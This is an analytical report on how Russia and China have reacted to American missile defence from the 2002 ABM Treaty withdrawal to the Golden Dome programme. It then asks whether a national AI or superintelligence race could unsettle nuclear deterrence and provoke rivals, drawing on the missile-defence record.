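*The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (Lazzari, 2008) concludes that SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to negotiate but also put a barrier in his way, and that he would probably have tried to end the Cold War even without SDI. He faced a growing economic crisis at home and wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and he kept pursuing arms cuts after he gave up on limiting SDI.

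## How have Russia and China responded to American missile defence since 2002?

Russia responded to the end of the ABM Treaty by keeping several warheads on its land-based missiles and by developing a few unusual weapons that could get round American interceptors. Over the same period, it cut its deployed long-range warheads by more than half. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020, and missile defence is one of several likely reasons. Both governments condemned Golden Dome within months of the order that created it, but there is little sign so far that the programme has changed what they build.

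### The end of the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from developing defences against missiles fired by terrorists or "rogue states", and that Russia was no longer an enemy. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Russia and the United States had signed that treaty in 1993 to get rid of land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which are tempting targets for a first strike. The Russian parliament had approved it in 2000 on the understanding that the United States would stay in the ABM Treaty.

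Russia gave up less than it might seem when it abandoned START II, because the treaty had never come into force. The Russian parliament had made it conditional on related agreements, some of which the United States had not ratified. Many Russian politicians also disliked the treaty because it banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia relied heavily on land-based missiles, and putting several warheads on each was the cheapest way to keep up its number of warheads. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty therefore removed an obstacle to a force that Russia already had reasons to want. From about 2010, Russia deployed the Yars, a new mobile missile that carries several warheads.

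Russia agreed to cut its deployed long-range warheads even though it knew the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty. Each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 of these warheads by the end of 2012, down from roughly 5,000 to 6,000. Putin had called the American withdrawal a mistake, but had also told Russians that it did not threaten their security.

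Predictions of an immediate arms race were therefore wrong. But the warhead limits in the Moscow Treaty are weaker evidence of calm than they appear, because the treaty had no inspection rules of its own and allowed both countries to keep the warheads they removed. Russia also could not afford to replace all its ageing Soviet missiles, so its force would probably have shrunk even without a treaty.

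With the ABM Treaty gone, Russia wanted limits on American interceptors in Europe. In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland to defend against Iranian missiles. Russia objected, and in November 2008 President Dmitry Medvedev threatened to station short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory next to Poland. Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009 and signed the New START arms control treaty with Medvedev the following year. In 2013 Obama cancelled another interceptor planned for Europe, which Russian officials had feared might shoot down their ICBMs.

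Russia did not slow its missile programmes in return. Its officials said they wanted a binding limit, because a later president could reverse a change of plan. This response is consistent with a fear of future defences, but it would also suit a government that intended to build its new missiles anyway.

### The weapons Putin presented in 2018

On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Putin presented new weapons in his annual address to parliament, showing animated films of some of them in flight. Lamb and Grego describe the announcement as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed, and Putin gave the same explanation. The history of the four most important nuclear weapons in the speech only partly supports this explanation.

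| Weapon | What it is | Origin | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Warhead that glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere | Soviet Albatros project, 1987 | In service since December 2019, on about a dozen missiles |
| Sarmat | Heavy ICBM with many warheads | About 2010, to replace a Soviet missile | One successful full flight in 2022 and a destructive failure in 2024; not in regular service |
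| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead | Start unclear; Russian television showed a diagram in 2015 | Putin announced a test under nuclear power in October 2025 |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Start unclear; flight tests reported from 2017 | Russia claimed a flight of 14,000 kilometres in October 2025 |

In 2020 Putin told Gerbert Yefremov, who had led the design bureau behind Avangard, that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had forced Russia to start designing hypersonic weapons. But Yefremov's bureau had proposed Avangard's predecessor, a gliding warhead called Albatros, 15 years before the withdrawal. Bush's decision to withdraw may have helped to revive the idea. Albatros was meant to evade the defences that might come out of SDI, so Avangard is still a response to American missile defence.

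Russia would probably have developed Sarmat even without American missile defence. It needed a successor to the R-36M2, a Soviet heavy missile that was nearing the end of its life. A Ukrainian company had designed the R-36M2 and helped to maintain it, but could not continue after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Missile defence does seem to have influenced some features of Sarmat's design. Putin said that the missile could attack over the South Pole, while most American radars and interceptors are positioned for threats from the north.

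Poseidon and Burevestnik are better evidence that Russia was responding to missile defence. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, would take many hours to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is much slower than a ballistic missile. Both need small reactors that are difficult and dangerous to build. In August 2019 an explosion during work that American officials linked to Burevestnik killed at least five Russian specialists. Russia already had hundreds of ballistic missiles, so it probably took this trouble because it doubted that they would always get through, or because it wanted to show that its attack could not be stopped.

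That second motive matters because Russia did not need any of these weapons to get past the defence the United States had. GMD's 44 interceptors, fired four at each target, could engage 11 objects. Russia had about 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. If an American first strike destroyed nine out of ten, about 155 would be left, and stopping them at four interceptors each would take 620, even if Russia used no decoys. Putin may have been preparing for a much larger American system, but he was also running for office, and the weapons made Russia look technologically equal to the United States.

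The changes in Russian forces were smaller than the speech implied. Russia has about a dozen Avangards, a modest hedge for a country of its size. Under New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, Russia reported 1,537 in 2011 and 1,549 in 2022. GMD grew from 30 interceptors to 44 in those years, while the number of Russian warheads that could be aimed at the United States barely changed. Russia spent its money on new kinds of weapons, as Soviet designers had planned to do against SDI.

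### Why the same defence matters more to China

A defence too small to trouble Russia may be large enough to trouble China. Before the mid-2000s China had about twenty ICBMs that could reach the United States, each with one warhead. If a first strike had destroyed nine out of ten, two would have survived, and the United States could have fired four interceptors at each with a total of eight. By 2020 China had about 116 land- and submarine-based missiles with the necessary range. Destroying nine out of ten of those would leave about 12, which would take about 46 interceptors to engage, slightly more than the 44 that GMD had.

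This calculation overstates how well the defence would work, because some Chinese missiles carry several warheads and China could add decoys. It also assumes a remarkably successful first strike. But it explains why American assurances that GMD is only for North Korea do not fully reassure Beijing, because an interceptor force of the right size for a small North Korean arsenal is also about the right size for the Chinese missiles left after a first strike.

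In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, says much of the dispute comes from ambiguity, for which he blames both governments. He thinks the Chinese concerns are genuine and widely shared among experts and officials. He traces them to SDI and says the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty made them much worse.

Chinese officials have not explained clearly what they fear. They complain about threats to their long-range nuclear missiles, to their shorter-range conventional missiles and to the privacy of their airspace, usually without ranking them. They rarely describe the war in which the problem would arise. Chinese experts tend to discuss a massive American first strike, although Zhao thinks a nuclear exchange is more likely to begin near Taiwan or the islands around it, after a conventional war escalates.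 American officials who hear this mixture can easily conclude that China really objects to American alliances in Asia.

American policy is unclear in other ways. The United States says it does not aim its homeland defences at China, but Chinese analysts cannot tell whether this restraint reflects good intentions or a lack of money and technology. If the reason is technical, the restraint will end when the technology improves. The United States has also not explained how China could distinguish a defence against North Korean ICBMs from one that works against Chinese ICBMs, or a regional defence from part of a national one.

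The United States deployed THAAD, a system for stopping shorter-range missiles, in South Korea to defend against North Korean attack. Its interceptors could not have stopped Chinese ICBMs on their way to America, but its radar could reach some distance into China, and Chinese experts worried that this would help other American defences. China punished South Korea by restricting tourism and the business of Lotte, the company that had provided land for the site. The deployment badly damaged China's relations with South Korea, even though it changed very little about the American ability to stop a Chinese nuclear attack.

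The Chinese response is ambiguous as well. Some prominent Chinese experts favour "system penetration", which means looking for weaknesses throughout the American military network instead of concentrating on missiles and decoys. China would then need cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and missiles accurate enough to hit American radars early in a war. Zhao points out that American observers could see this as preparation to attack, rightly or wrongly. Chinese alarm about missile defence also makes it easier for the country's weapons developers to get money.

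The American satellites that watch for nuclear attack can also help regional defences to intercept Chinese conventional missiles. In a crisis, China might attack the satellites to weaken those defences, and the United States might think it was about to suffer a nuclear strike.

### China's build-up

China does not publish the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. Zhao gives about 320 warheads for 2020. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon put the total in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces from public information, estimated about 600 in 2025. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found three new missile fields in northern China with about 300 silos in total. The Pentagon thinks China has since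 put missiles in more than 100 of them.

The timing of China's nuclear expansion makes it harder to attribute to GMD. The United States deployed its first interceptors in 2004 and reached 44 in 2017. China's arsenal grew slowly throughout that period, then roughly doubled in about five years while the number of American interceptors stayed the same. Silos and warheads take years to plan, which would explain some of the delay. In 2019 and 2020, the United States also studied space-based interceptors and tested a regional interceptor against an ICBM-class target. Those events could have strengthened the case for expansion, but they do not seem significant enough to have caused it alone.

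Another of Zhao's explanations is that Chinese leaders have changed their minds about how much deterrence is enough. In the mid-1980s China had about 240 nuclear weapons to America's 23,000, a ratio of nearly 1 to 100. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang found that leaders at the time thought this was adequate, because an attacker could never be certain of destroying all the weapons. By 2020 the ratio was about 1 to 12, and Chinese missiles were far more advanced. Yet Chinese experts were no more confident than before, and some thought strengthening the deterrent had become more urgent.

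Status may be part of the reason China is building more nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders since Deng Xiaoping have linked nuclear weapons to the country's standing as a great power, and Xi Jinping has called the missile force a "strategic underpinning" of that standing. China can also afford more weapons than it could in the 1980s. Its military planners appear to want different nuclear options for different wars, which requires more weapons than a plan to fire everything at once.

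American offensive weapons have changed too. Chinese experts argued for years that cuts in the American arsenal had not made China safer, since the United States could still destroy China's nuclear forces many times over with its increasingly accurate missiles. They also worry about conventional precision weapons, which an American president might be more willing to use against missile sites because they would not break the taboo on nuclear weapons. Better satellites and faster data processing would help the United States find mobile missiles. All these capabilities increase the number of weapons China could lose before the United States fired any interceptors, so China has dug long tunnels to protect its missiles.

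Relations between China and the United States also worsened. The United States put China back into its nuclear war plans in 1992, ten years after removing it. Crises followed over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Ellis's explanation, that China wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, fits both this history and Zhao's view that a nuclear exchange would probably start in the region.

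The silo fields are consistent with either explanation. An attacker would have to aim at least one warhead at each silo, so the fields protect China against a nuclear or conventional first strike. If more missiles survive such a strike, China can also send more warheads against the interceptors.

The purpose of another Chinese weapon is easier to infer. In the summer of 2021, according to American officials, China tested a gliding vehicle that travelled most of the way round the world before descending. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. A weapon of this type could reach the United States from the south, away from the radars that support GMD. Ordinary ICBMs would do the same damage more cheaply, so the main military reason to build it would be to avoid missile defences. Nobody outside China knows whether China will deploy it in large numbers.

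Missile defence therefore probably affected the kinds of weapons China developed more than the total number. Zhao asks how much China's sense of insecurity would change if the United States resolved all of China's concerns about missile defence, and says this is very hard to answer without Chinese documents. The same lack of documents makes it hard to test the claim by some American experts that missile defence explains little of the build-up.

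### Did the reactions outweigh the benefits?

Congress asked this question in its defence law for 2020. In reply, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Defending the Homeland* concluded that other countries' reactions had not so far undermined the benefits of American homeland defence. This is the most important official finding against the argument that limited defences do more harm than good.

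According to the study, Russia used American defences to justify a large programme of new weapons, and its behaviour harmed arms control. Concern about the defences also influenced the expansion of China's forces, although it was "only one of many factors". But neither country had changed the strategic balance. Both could still overwhelm GMD, and the United States could still deter them.

The laboratory did credit GMD with some protection against North Korea. It argued that without GMD, the United States would have had less room to negotiate in a crisis, and its allies would have been less sure that it would take risks for them. GMD had also kept pace with North Korean missiles until then. The spread of long-range missiles that many experts had expected in the late 1990s had not happened, although the laboratory did not credit missile defence for this.

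The finding depends on what counts as a benefit. The laboratory took GMD's main benefit to be protection from North Korea, then asked whether Russian and Chinese actions had undermined it. They could hardly have done so, since a new Russian torpedo does not make an American interceptor worse at hitting a North Korean warhead. To judge whether GMD was worth having, a government would need to weigh that protection against the extra danger from Russia and China, which is a harder comparison. It would also need to know how good the protection is, which the American Physical Society panel rated as low.

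The study is nonetheless evidence against the common exaggeration that American defences seriously upset the nuclear balance. If they had, there should have been some sign of it after 15 years, but Russia had not increased its number of deployed warheads, and the growth of China's arsenal had other plausible causes.

The laboratory also warned that its conclusion might not last. It wrote around 2020, before outside researchers found the Chinese silo fields, and already thought North Korea's missiles might outpace GMD. The Pentagon was considering a "layered" defence that would add regional interceptors to the national system. These interceptors would be easier to produce in large numbers, so Russia and China would "almost certainly" view the plan with suspicion. Golden Dome is far more ambitious than that plan.

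### Golden Dome before it exists

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome programme on 27 January 2025. Unlike earlier American policy, the order openly covers Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. The United States still has none of the orbital interceptors the order calls for, so Golden Dome is a good test of whether an announcement and a budget can alarm rivals by themselves.

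Outsiders have had trouble finding out what Golden Dome consists of. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Trump promised to finish the programme within three years for $175 billion. Its head, General Guetlein, later raised the figure to $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with about 60 percent going to interceptors in orbit.

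Guetlein objects that outside estimates misunderstand the Pentagon's design. He may be right. The budget office made a similar point when it called its own estimate "one illustrative approach", as quoted in AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon kept the design secret and refused to brief the office's analysts, so outsiders cannot check his objection.

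The two figures almost certainly describe different systems. The orbital interceptors in the budget office's version would cost about $720 billion, nearly four times Guetlein's whole budget. He must be planning far fewer interceptors, expecting them to be far cheaper, or leaving most of the cost until after the ten years his budget covers. Russia could wait to respond to a small constellation, but if the interceptors turned out to be cheap, the United States might add thousands more within a few years.

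Because of secrecy, the order is the best public guide foreign planners have to American aims. The limited first stage that Guetlein described in September 2026 might reassure them a little. Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack might even help stability by giving them time to think before retaliating, as Fluckey once suggested about the Moscow system. But the order remains in force, and the second stage, planned for 2035, would use beam weapons and other new technology. Chinese silos and Russian missiles that enter service in the next few years will still be there in 2035.

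Funding so far is small compared with the ambition. In July 2025 Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence on top of the normal budget, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. The Space Force is running a competition for these interceptors with $3.2 billion in prizes, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first round of ground tests. By early December the Pentagon had removed several of them, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition because of poor results in that round, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Adevărul's *Why Trump's "Golden Dome" Shield Risks the Fate of Reagan's "Star Wars"*.

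### What Moscow and Beijing said

Russia and China made their main accusation on 8 May 2025, little more than three months after the order. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) called the programme "deeply destabilizing". Liang (2025) notes in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* that the statement came shortly before Trump publicly presented his plans. The two governments could not have been reacting to a design, because none was public yet.

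Russia and China described the danger as one of ragged retaliation. They argued that the United States could use nuclear and conventional weapons to destroy most of an opponent's forces and then rely on missile defence "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They connected this to the part of the order about destroying missiles before launch. Their argument does not depend on Golden Dome being able to stop a full attack, and they did not claim that it could.

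In the same statement, Russia and China criticised NATO's expansion, American intermediate-range missiles, the sharing of nuclear weapons with allies, and a submarine agreement between the United States, Britain and Australia. They would have had these grievances without Golden Dome, but it was a useful addition to the list. They promised to "counter" attempts at military superiority, but announced no new weapons.

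Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026) notes that Putin and Xi repeated the charge when they met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, a week after Xi received Trump there. According to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, they now called the project "an obvious threat to strategic stability". The Russian text in RIA Novosti's *Russia and China Warned of the Consequences of the "Golden Dome" Project* (2026) adds that interceptors in orbit would greatly increase the risk of fighting in space. That day, Russia also released film of its troops loading nuclear warheads onto mobile missile launchers during an exercise.

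These statements are sincere in that they repeat what Russian and Chinese experts have said in private for decades. But both governments also gain if American allies and voters blame Washington for the arms race, and they can make the accusation without building anything. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in China and promised to maintain strategic stability, according to a White House announcement in RT's *Leaders of Russia, the US and China Pledged to Support Strategic Stability* (2026). They could all make this promise without agreeing about Golden Dome, because they mean different things by "strategic stability".

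Critics of the programme expect rivals to respond with more than words. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the programme could cause an arms race without giving the protection it promises. Lamb and Grego think that trying to build the system will "almost certainly" increase the nuclear threat to the United States, whether or not it works, because rivals will respond to its budget and its aims. They expect more warheads, gliding weapons and attacks on satellites.

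Supporters can reply that Russia and China were already building all of these. Avangard entered service five years before the order, and most of China's new silos were finished or under construction by 2022. American restraint towards both countries had not prevented either development. Supporters argue that if Russia and China will expand their arsenals whatever the United States does, the United States may as well have the defence. This is a strong reply to the claim that Golden Dome caused the present arsenals, but it does not show that several thousand interceptors in orbit would make no difference to the arsenals of 2035.

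According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the budget office wrote that the strategic consequences of its notional system were unclear "because they hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability".

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear forces. Such limits had existed for more than fifty years, apart from some gaps between treaties. Golden Dome did not cause the lapse. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine and almost two years before Trump ordered Golden Dome.

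Missile defence did affect Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits after it expired. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. He added that Russia would watch American preparations to put interceptors in space, and that carrying out those plans could end the arrangement. He was willing to limit Russia's warheads while Golden Dome was still a research programme. Russia and the United States had not reached an agreement when the treaty expired, and the following May Putin and Xi called American policy "irresponsible".

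Americans who opposed extending the limits argued, according to Reuters, that the United States needed to be free of them because of China's rapid build-up. China refuses to join talks between the two larger powers, and Russia supports its refusal. To the extent that American defences encouraged China's build-up, they may have contributed indirectly to the end of the limits. Both the build-up and the end of the limits had other causes, so the effect could be small.

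Russia is now free to add warheads to its existing missiles, but in November 2026, nine months after New START expired, Lamb and Grego still described this as a possibility. Such a change is harder to detect without inspections, because analysts can count silos in satellite images but not the warheads inside a missile.

### Weapons in orbit

China may already have tested its own orbital interceptor. In December 2026 Reuters reported that a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October. The story, which the Straits Times carried as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, cites three unnamed people familiar with the test, who did not say whether the projectile hit. China has described the satellite's mission as research on the space environment.

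China launched the satellite in March, so if the report is right, it was already in orbit when Xi signed the statement in May condemning interceptors in space. After the story appeared, China's foreign ministry repeated that the country opposed an arms race in space.

The dates make it uncertain whether the test was a response to Golden Dome. The launch came 14 months after Trump's order, which is a short time to develop such a weapon from nothing. China probably began earlier, perhaps because the United States had been discussing orbital interceptors since at least 2019, or because it wanted them for its own purposes. An interceptor in orbit also would not help Chinese warheads get through an American defence unless China used it to attack the defence's satellites. The interceptor could do that well before it could stop missiles reliably.

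American intelligence officials believe Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* (2026). A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites, which would make the weapon effective against a constellation of interceptors. But American officials made their suspicion public in February 2024, almost a year before the order, so the original target is more likely to have been commercial networks such as Starlink, which Ukraine was using against Russian forces.

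In September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. Trump, when asked about the Chinese test, answered, "We test weapons in space." Russia and China have long proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States has rejected it because it would not deal properly with ground-based anti-satellite weapons, which Russia and China both have, and because nobody could reliably check compliance.

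Congress could cancel Golden Dome's orbital interceptors before their first flight test, even though China may already have tested one of its own. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in September 2026 that the next large payment Trump had requested was unlikely to pass. The Democrats, many of whom are sceptical of the programme, are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Guetlein has also said that he will not go ahead with interceptors in orbit if they cost too much.

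## Could an AI programme alarm rivals whether or not it succeeds?

A government that tried to win military dominance through AI could alarm its rivals even if it failed. Several researchers have argued this, but there is little sign so far that Beijing sees the American AI effort this way. The history of missile defence makes the argument more believable for AI that helps find submarines or stop missiles. It is a weaker guide to a race for superintelligence, because AI is also a commercial product, nobody knows what superintelligence could do, and an AI system that went wrong could itself be dangerous.

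### The claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Some Americans want their country to develop such systems first because they expect the winner to gain a military advantage so decisive that other states could not resist or deter it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

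A bid for advantage through AI could lead rivals to arm, attack or refuse to cooperate even if the advantage never came. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American project pulls ahead of China's and stays under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a new superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The scenario is imagined, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

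Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, include a leak-proof missile defence among the things people fear AI might make possible. They argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

The political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals could defeat a missile shield designed by AI, in a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares such a shield with Reagan's "Star Wars" and with Golden Dome, and cites Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo, as a sign of how states might get round it. The idea that a failed AI programme would unsettle rivals, as failed missile defences did, is an inference from the nuclear record, and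 there is not yet evidence from an AI programme to support or refute it.

The comparison with missile defence is safest for AI that does a specific job in nuclear war, such as tracking submarines or guiding interceptors, because such a system would threaten a rival's second strike in the same way. The comparison needs more care for a national race to AGI or superintelligence, which is a much broader undertaking.

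### AI for finding submarines and stopping missiles

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Drones could watch for mobile missile launchers, and software could combine their images with other intelligence to follow the launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project aimed to train algorithms to track better than humans.

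Horowitz also explains why this might not work. An attacker that finds a launcher has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher moves. After half an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Underwater drones have little room for batteries, and communicating with them is difficult. Watching even the few routes that British and Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve too.

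Fearon adds that too many things would have to go right at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 submarines and launchers would have only about a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. If AI raised the chance against each target to 99 percent, there would still be an almost one in five chance that at least one survived. The defender could also make the search harder by adding decoys.

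A smaller improvement could still matter to a country with few missiles. In the earlier example for 2020, a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of China's long-range missiles left about 12, slightly too many for GMD to engage. If AI had helped the United States destroy 95 percent, about six would have been left, which GMD could have engaged with 24 of its 44 interceptors. AI could therefore make an existing missile defence look more threatening even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

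This calculation, which neither Horowitz nor Fearon makes, applies the argument about ragged retaliation to AI. It has the same weakness as that argument, because good decoys could protect the surviving missiles.

Rivals might react before any of this technology worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI able to locate nuclear forces would undermine deterrence, and that "the mere impression" of such an ability might do so too. They take the second point from a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn.

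During the dispute over the Tallinn line, satellites could count the launchers but not show how well they worked. This suggests how an AI programme could alarm rivals whether or not it succeeds. Tracking software would be even harder to judge from outside, because a satellite cannot photograph it.

### Why a race could invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the case for racing to superintelligence should also expect rivals to try to stop the race by force. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman examine what else would be true if these assumptions were correct, without defending them.

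China and Russia would then know that a successful American project would end their ability to deter the United States. They could do nothing about it once it had succeeded, so they would have to act before then. They might attack the data centres that train AI systems or the factories that make the chips.

An attack on the United States could start a nuclear war, which would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. But Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect to keep a limited attack from escalating, whether it used cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The rival might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

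They see three ways in which the United States could race without provoking this response, and they find problems with each:

- Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide its progress. But the project would need so much electricity, equipment and skilled labour that China would probably notice.
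- China might think it could win. But the race would then be so close that neither side would have time to make its systems safe.

Espionage makes the problem worse. The United States loses its lead if China can steal the results of American research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would work as its supporters expect, but their argument does not depend on this. The rival attacks before the project is finished, when it has only a forecast to go on, and it would have the same reason to attack if it believed a mistaken forecast. The political scientist Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, describes the main danger as an attack meant to stop "a rival's real or imagined progress" in AI. In his view, what leaders expect of AGI matters more to stability than how quickly it is approaching.

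Mueller is less convinced that fear would lead to a major war. Leaders are usually reluctant to start wars they know to be very risky, and he sees no reason why disputes over AI should differ unless leaders come to think AI has made the world much more dangerous. He worries more about sabotage, cyberattacks and the killing of researchers. A government that expects to hide its part in such an attack is hard to deter, and a small attack can grow into a large one.

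There is little direct evidence that countries losing an AI race would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly started fighting. Players do not risk their own cities, so they may be readier to attack than a real government would be.

The missile defence record also gives some reason to doubt that a rival would attack. No rival ever bombed an American missile defence site. The Soviet Union could wait because it expected its countermeasures to defeat SDI. Katzke and Futerman rule out this option by assuming that the winner would gain an advantage nobody could counter. If countermeasures would work against a superintelligent opponent, a frightened rival would have a safer option than attacking.

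### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon thinks countermeasures would work. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy or block nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons. He considers a near-perfect missile defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. A rival could use warheads that change course at random, which no computer could predict, and surround them with decoys. It could also avoid the defence by smuggling small bombs into the defending country or sending them into that country's ports on underwater drones.

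Fearon relies partly on work by Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could perform some of the calculations needed to combine data from many sensors, however clever its software. Fearon also thinks that states could protect the systems that control their nuclear weapons by isolating them more thoroughly from outside networks. A state that feared interference with its missiles could program them before launch and let them fly without further instructions. He admits that this would be dangerous, so the countermeasures might preserve deterrence while making an accident more likely.

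Fearon also objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could brainwash a country's leaders, no countermeasure would help, and nuclear weapons might not be among the five most urgent problems. Such a debate cannot guide policy, because people can always imagine a worse threat. The rule for deciding when to hedge against a missile defence has the same flaw.

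In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how a small lead might grow quickly once AI systems could do AI research themselves. The leader could use its advantage to build up its economy, interfere with its rivals' AI work and develop new weapons. But Delaney thinks an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive.

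Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the lead matters more than who gets there first. In their example, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might be unable to dominate one at level 29. A race could therefore end with very capable AI on both sides and no winner.

Fearon's case is strong against methods people can describe today but weaker against methods nobody has thought of, and he accepts that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" hardly counts as a definition. The physicists who examined SDI in 1987 had an easier task because they could measure how far the beam weapons of the day fell short. Nobody can say how far present AI is from defeating nuclear deterrence, or whether more intelligence would be enough to do it.

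Forecasts do not settle the matter either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI an even chance of being able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly in recent years. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few argue that it has already arrived. AI systems that write code already play a crucial role in building new ones, which may be an early stage of the feedback that Delaney describes.

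Forecasts written in 2025 for the RAND and Perry World House volume also differed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, thought AGI could emerge in the early to mid-2030s. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, and thought economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Some of the disagreement comes from the forecasts' different definitions.

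Soviet leaders who asked their scientists about SDI could learn roughly how much time they had. A government that asks about AGI today will hear dates ranging from now to the middle of the century. Even if it knew the right date, it would not know whether AGI could defeat its nuclear deterrent. No government can rule out a decisive advantage from AI as confidently as Soviet experts could rule out a perfect shield against their missiles. This uncertainty makes a hedge easier to justify, but it also means that nobody can show the hedge is needed.

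### Worst-case planning

Planners who overrate a missile defence out of caution could overrate AI for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race could make miscalculation less likely, because governments would spend less time guessing. Brundage takes the opposite view in the same volume. He argues that pressure to go fast leads companies and countries to neglect safety, and that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Kreps's proposal would help only if the race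 was open, and governments that fear each other have reasons to keep secrets.

Horowitz writes that users of a new technology often expect too much of it at first. After some disappointments they may trust it less than it deserves, and their expectations match its performance only later. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles long after other designs had proved better.

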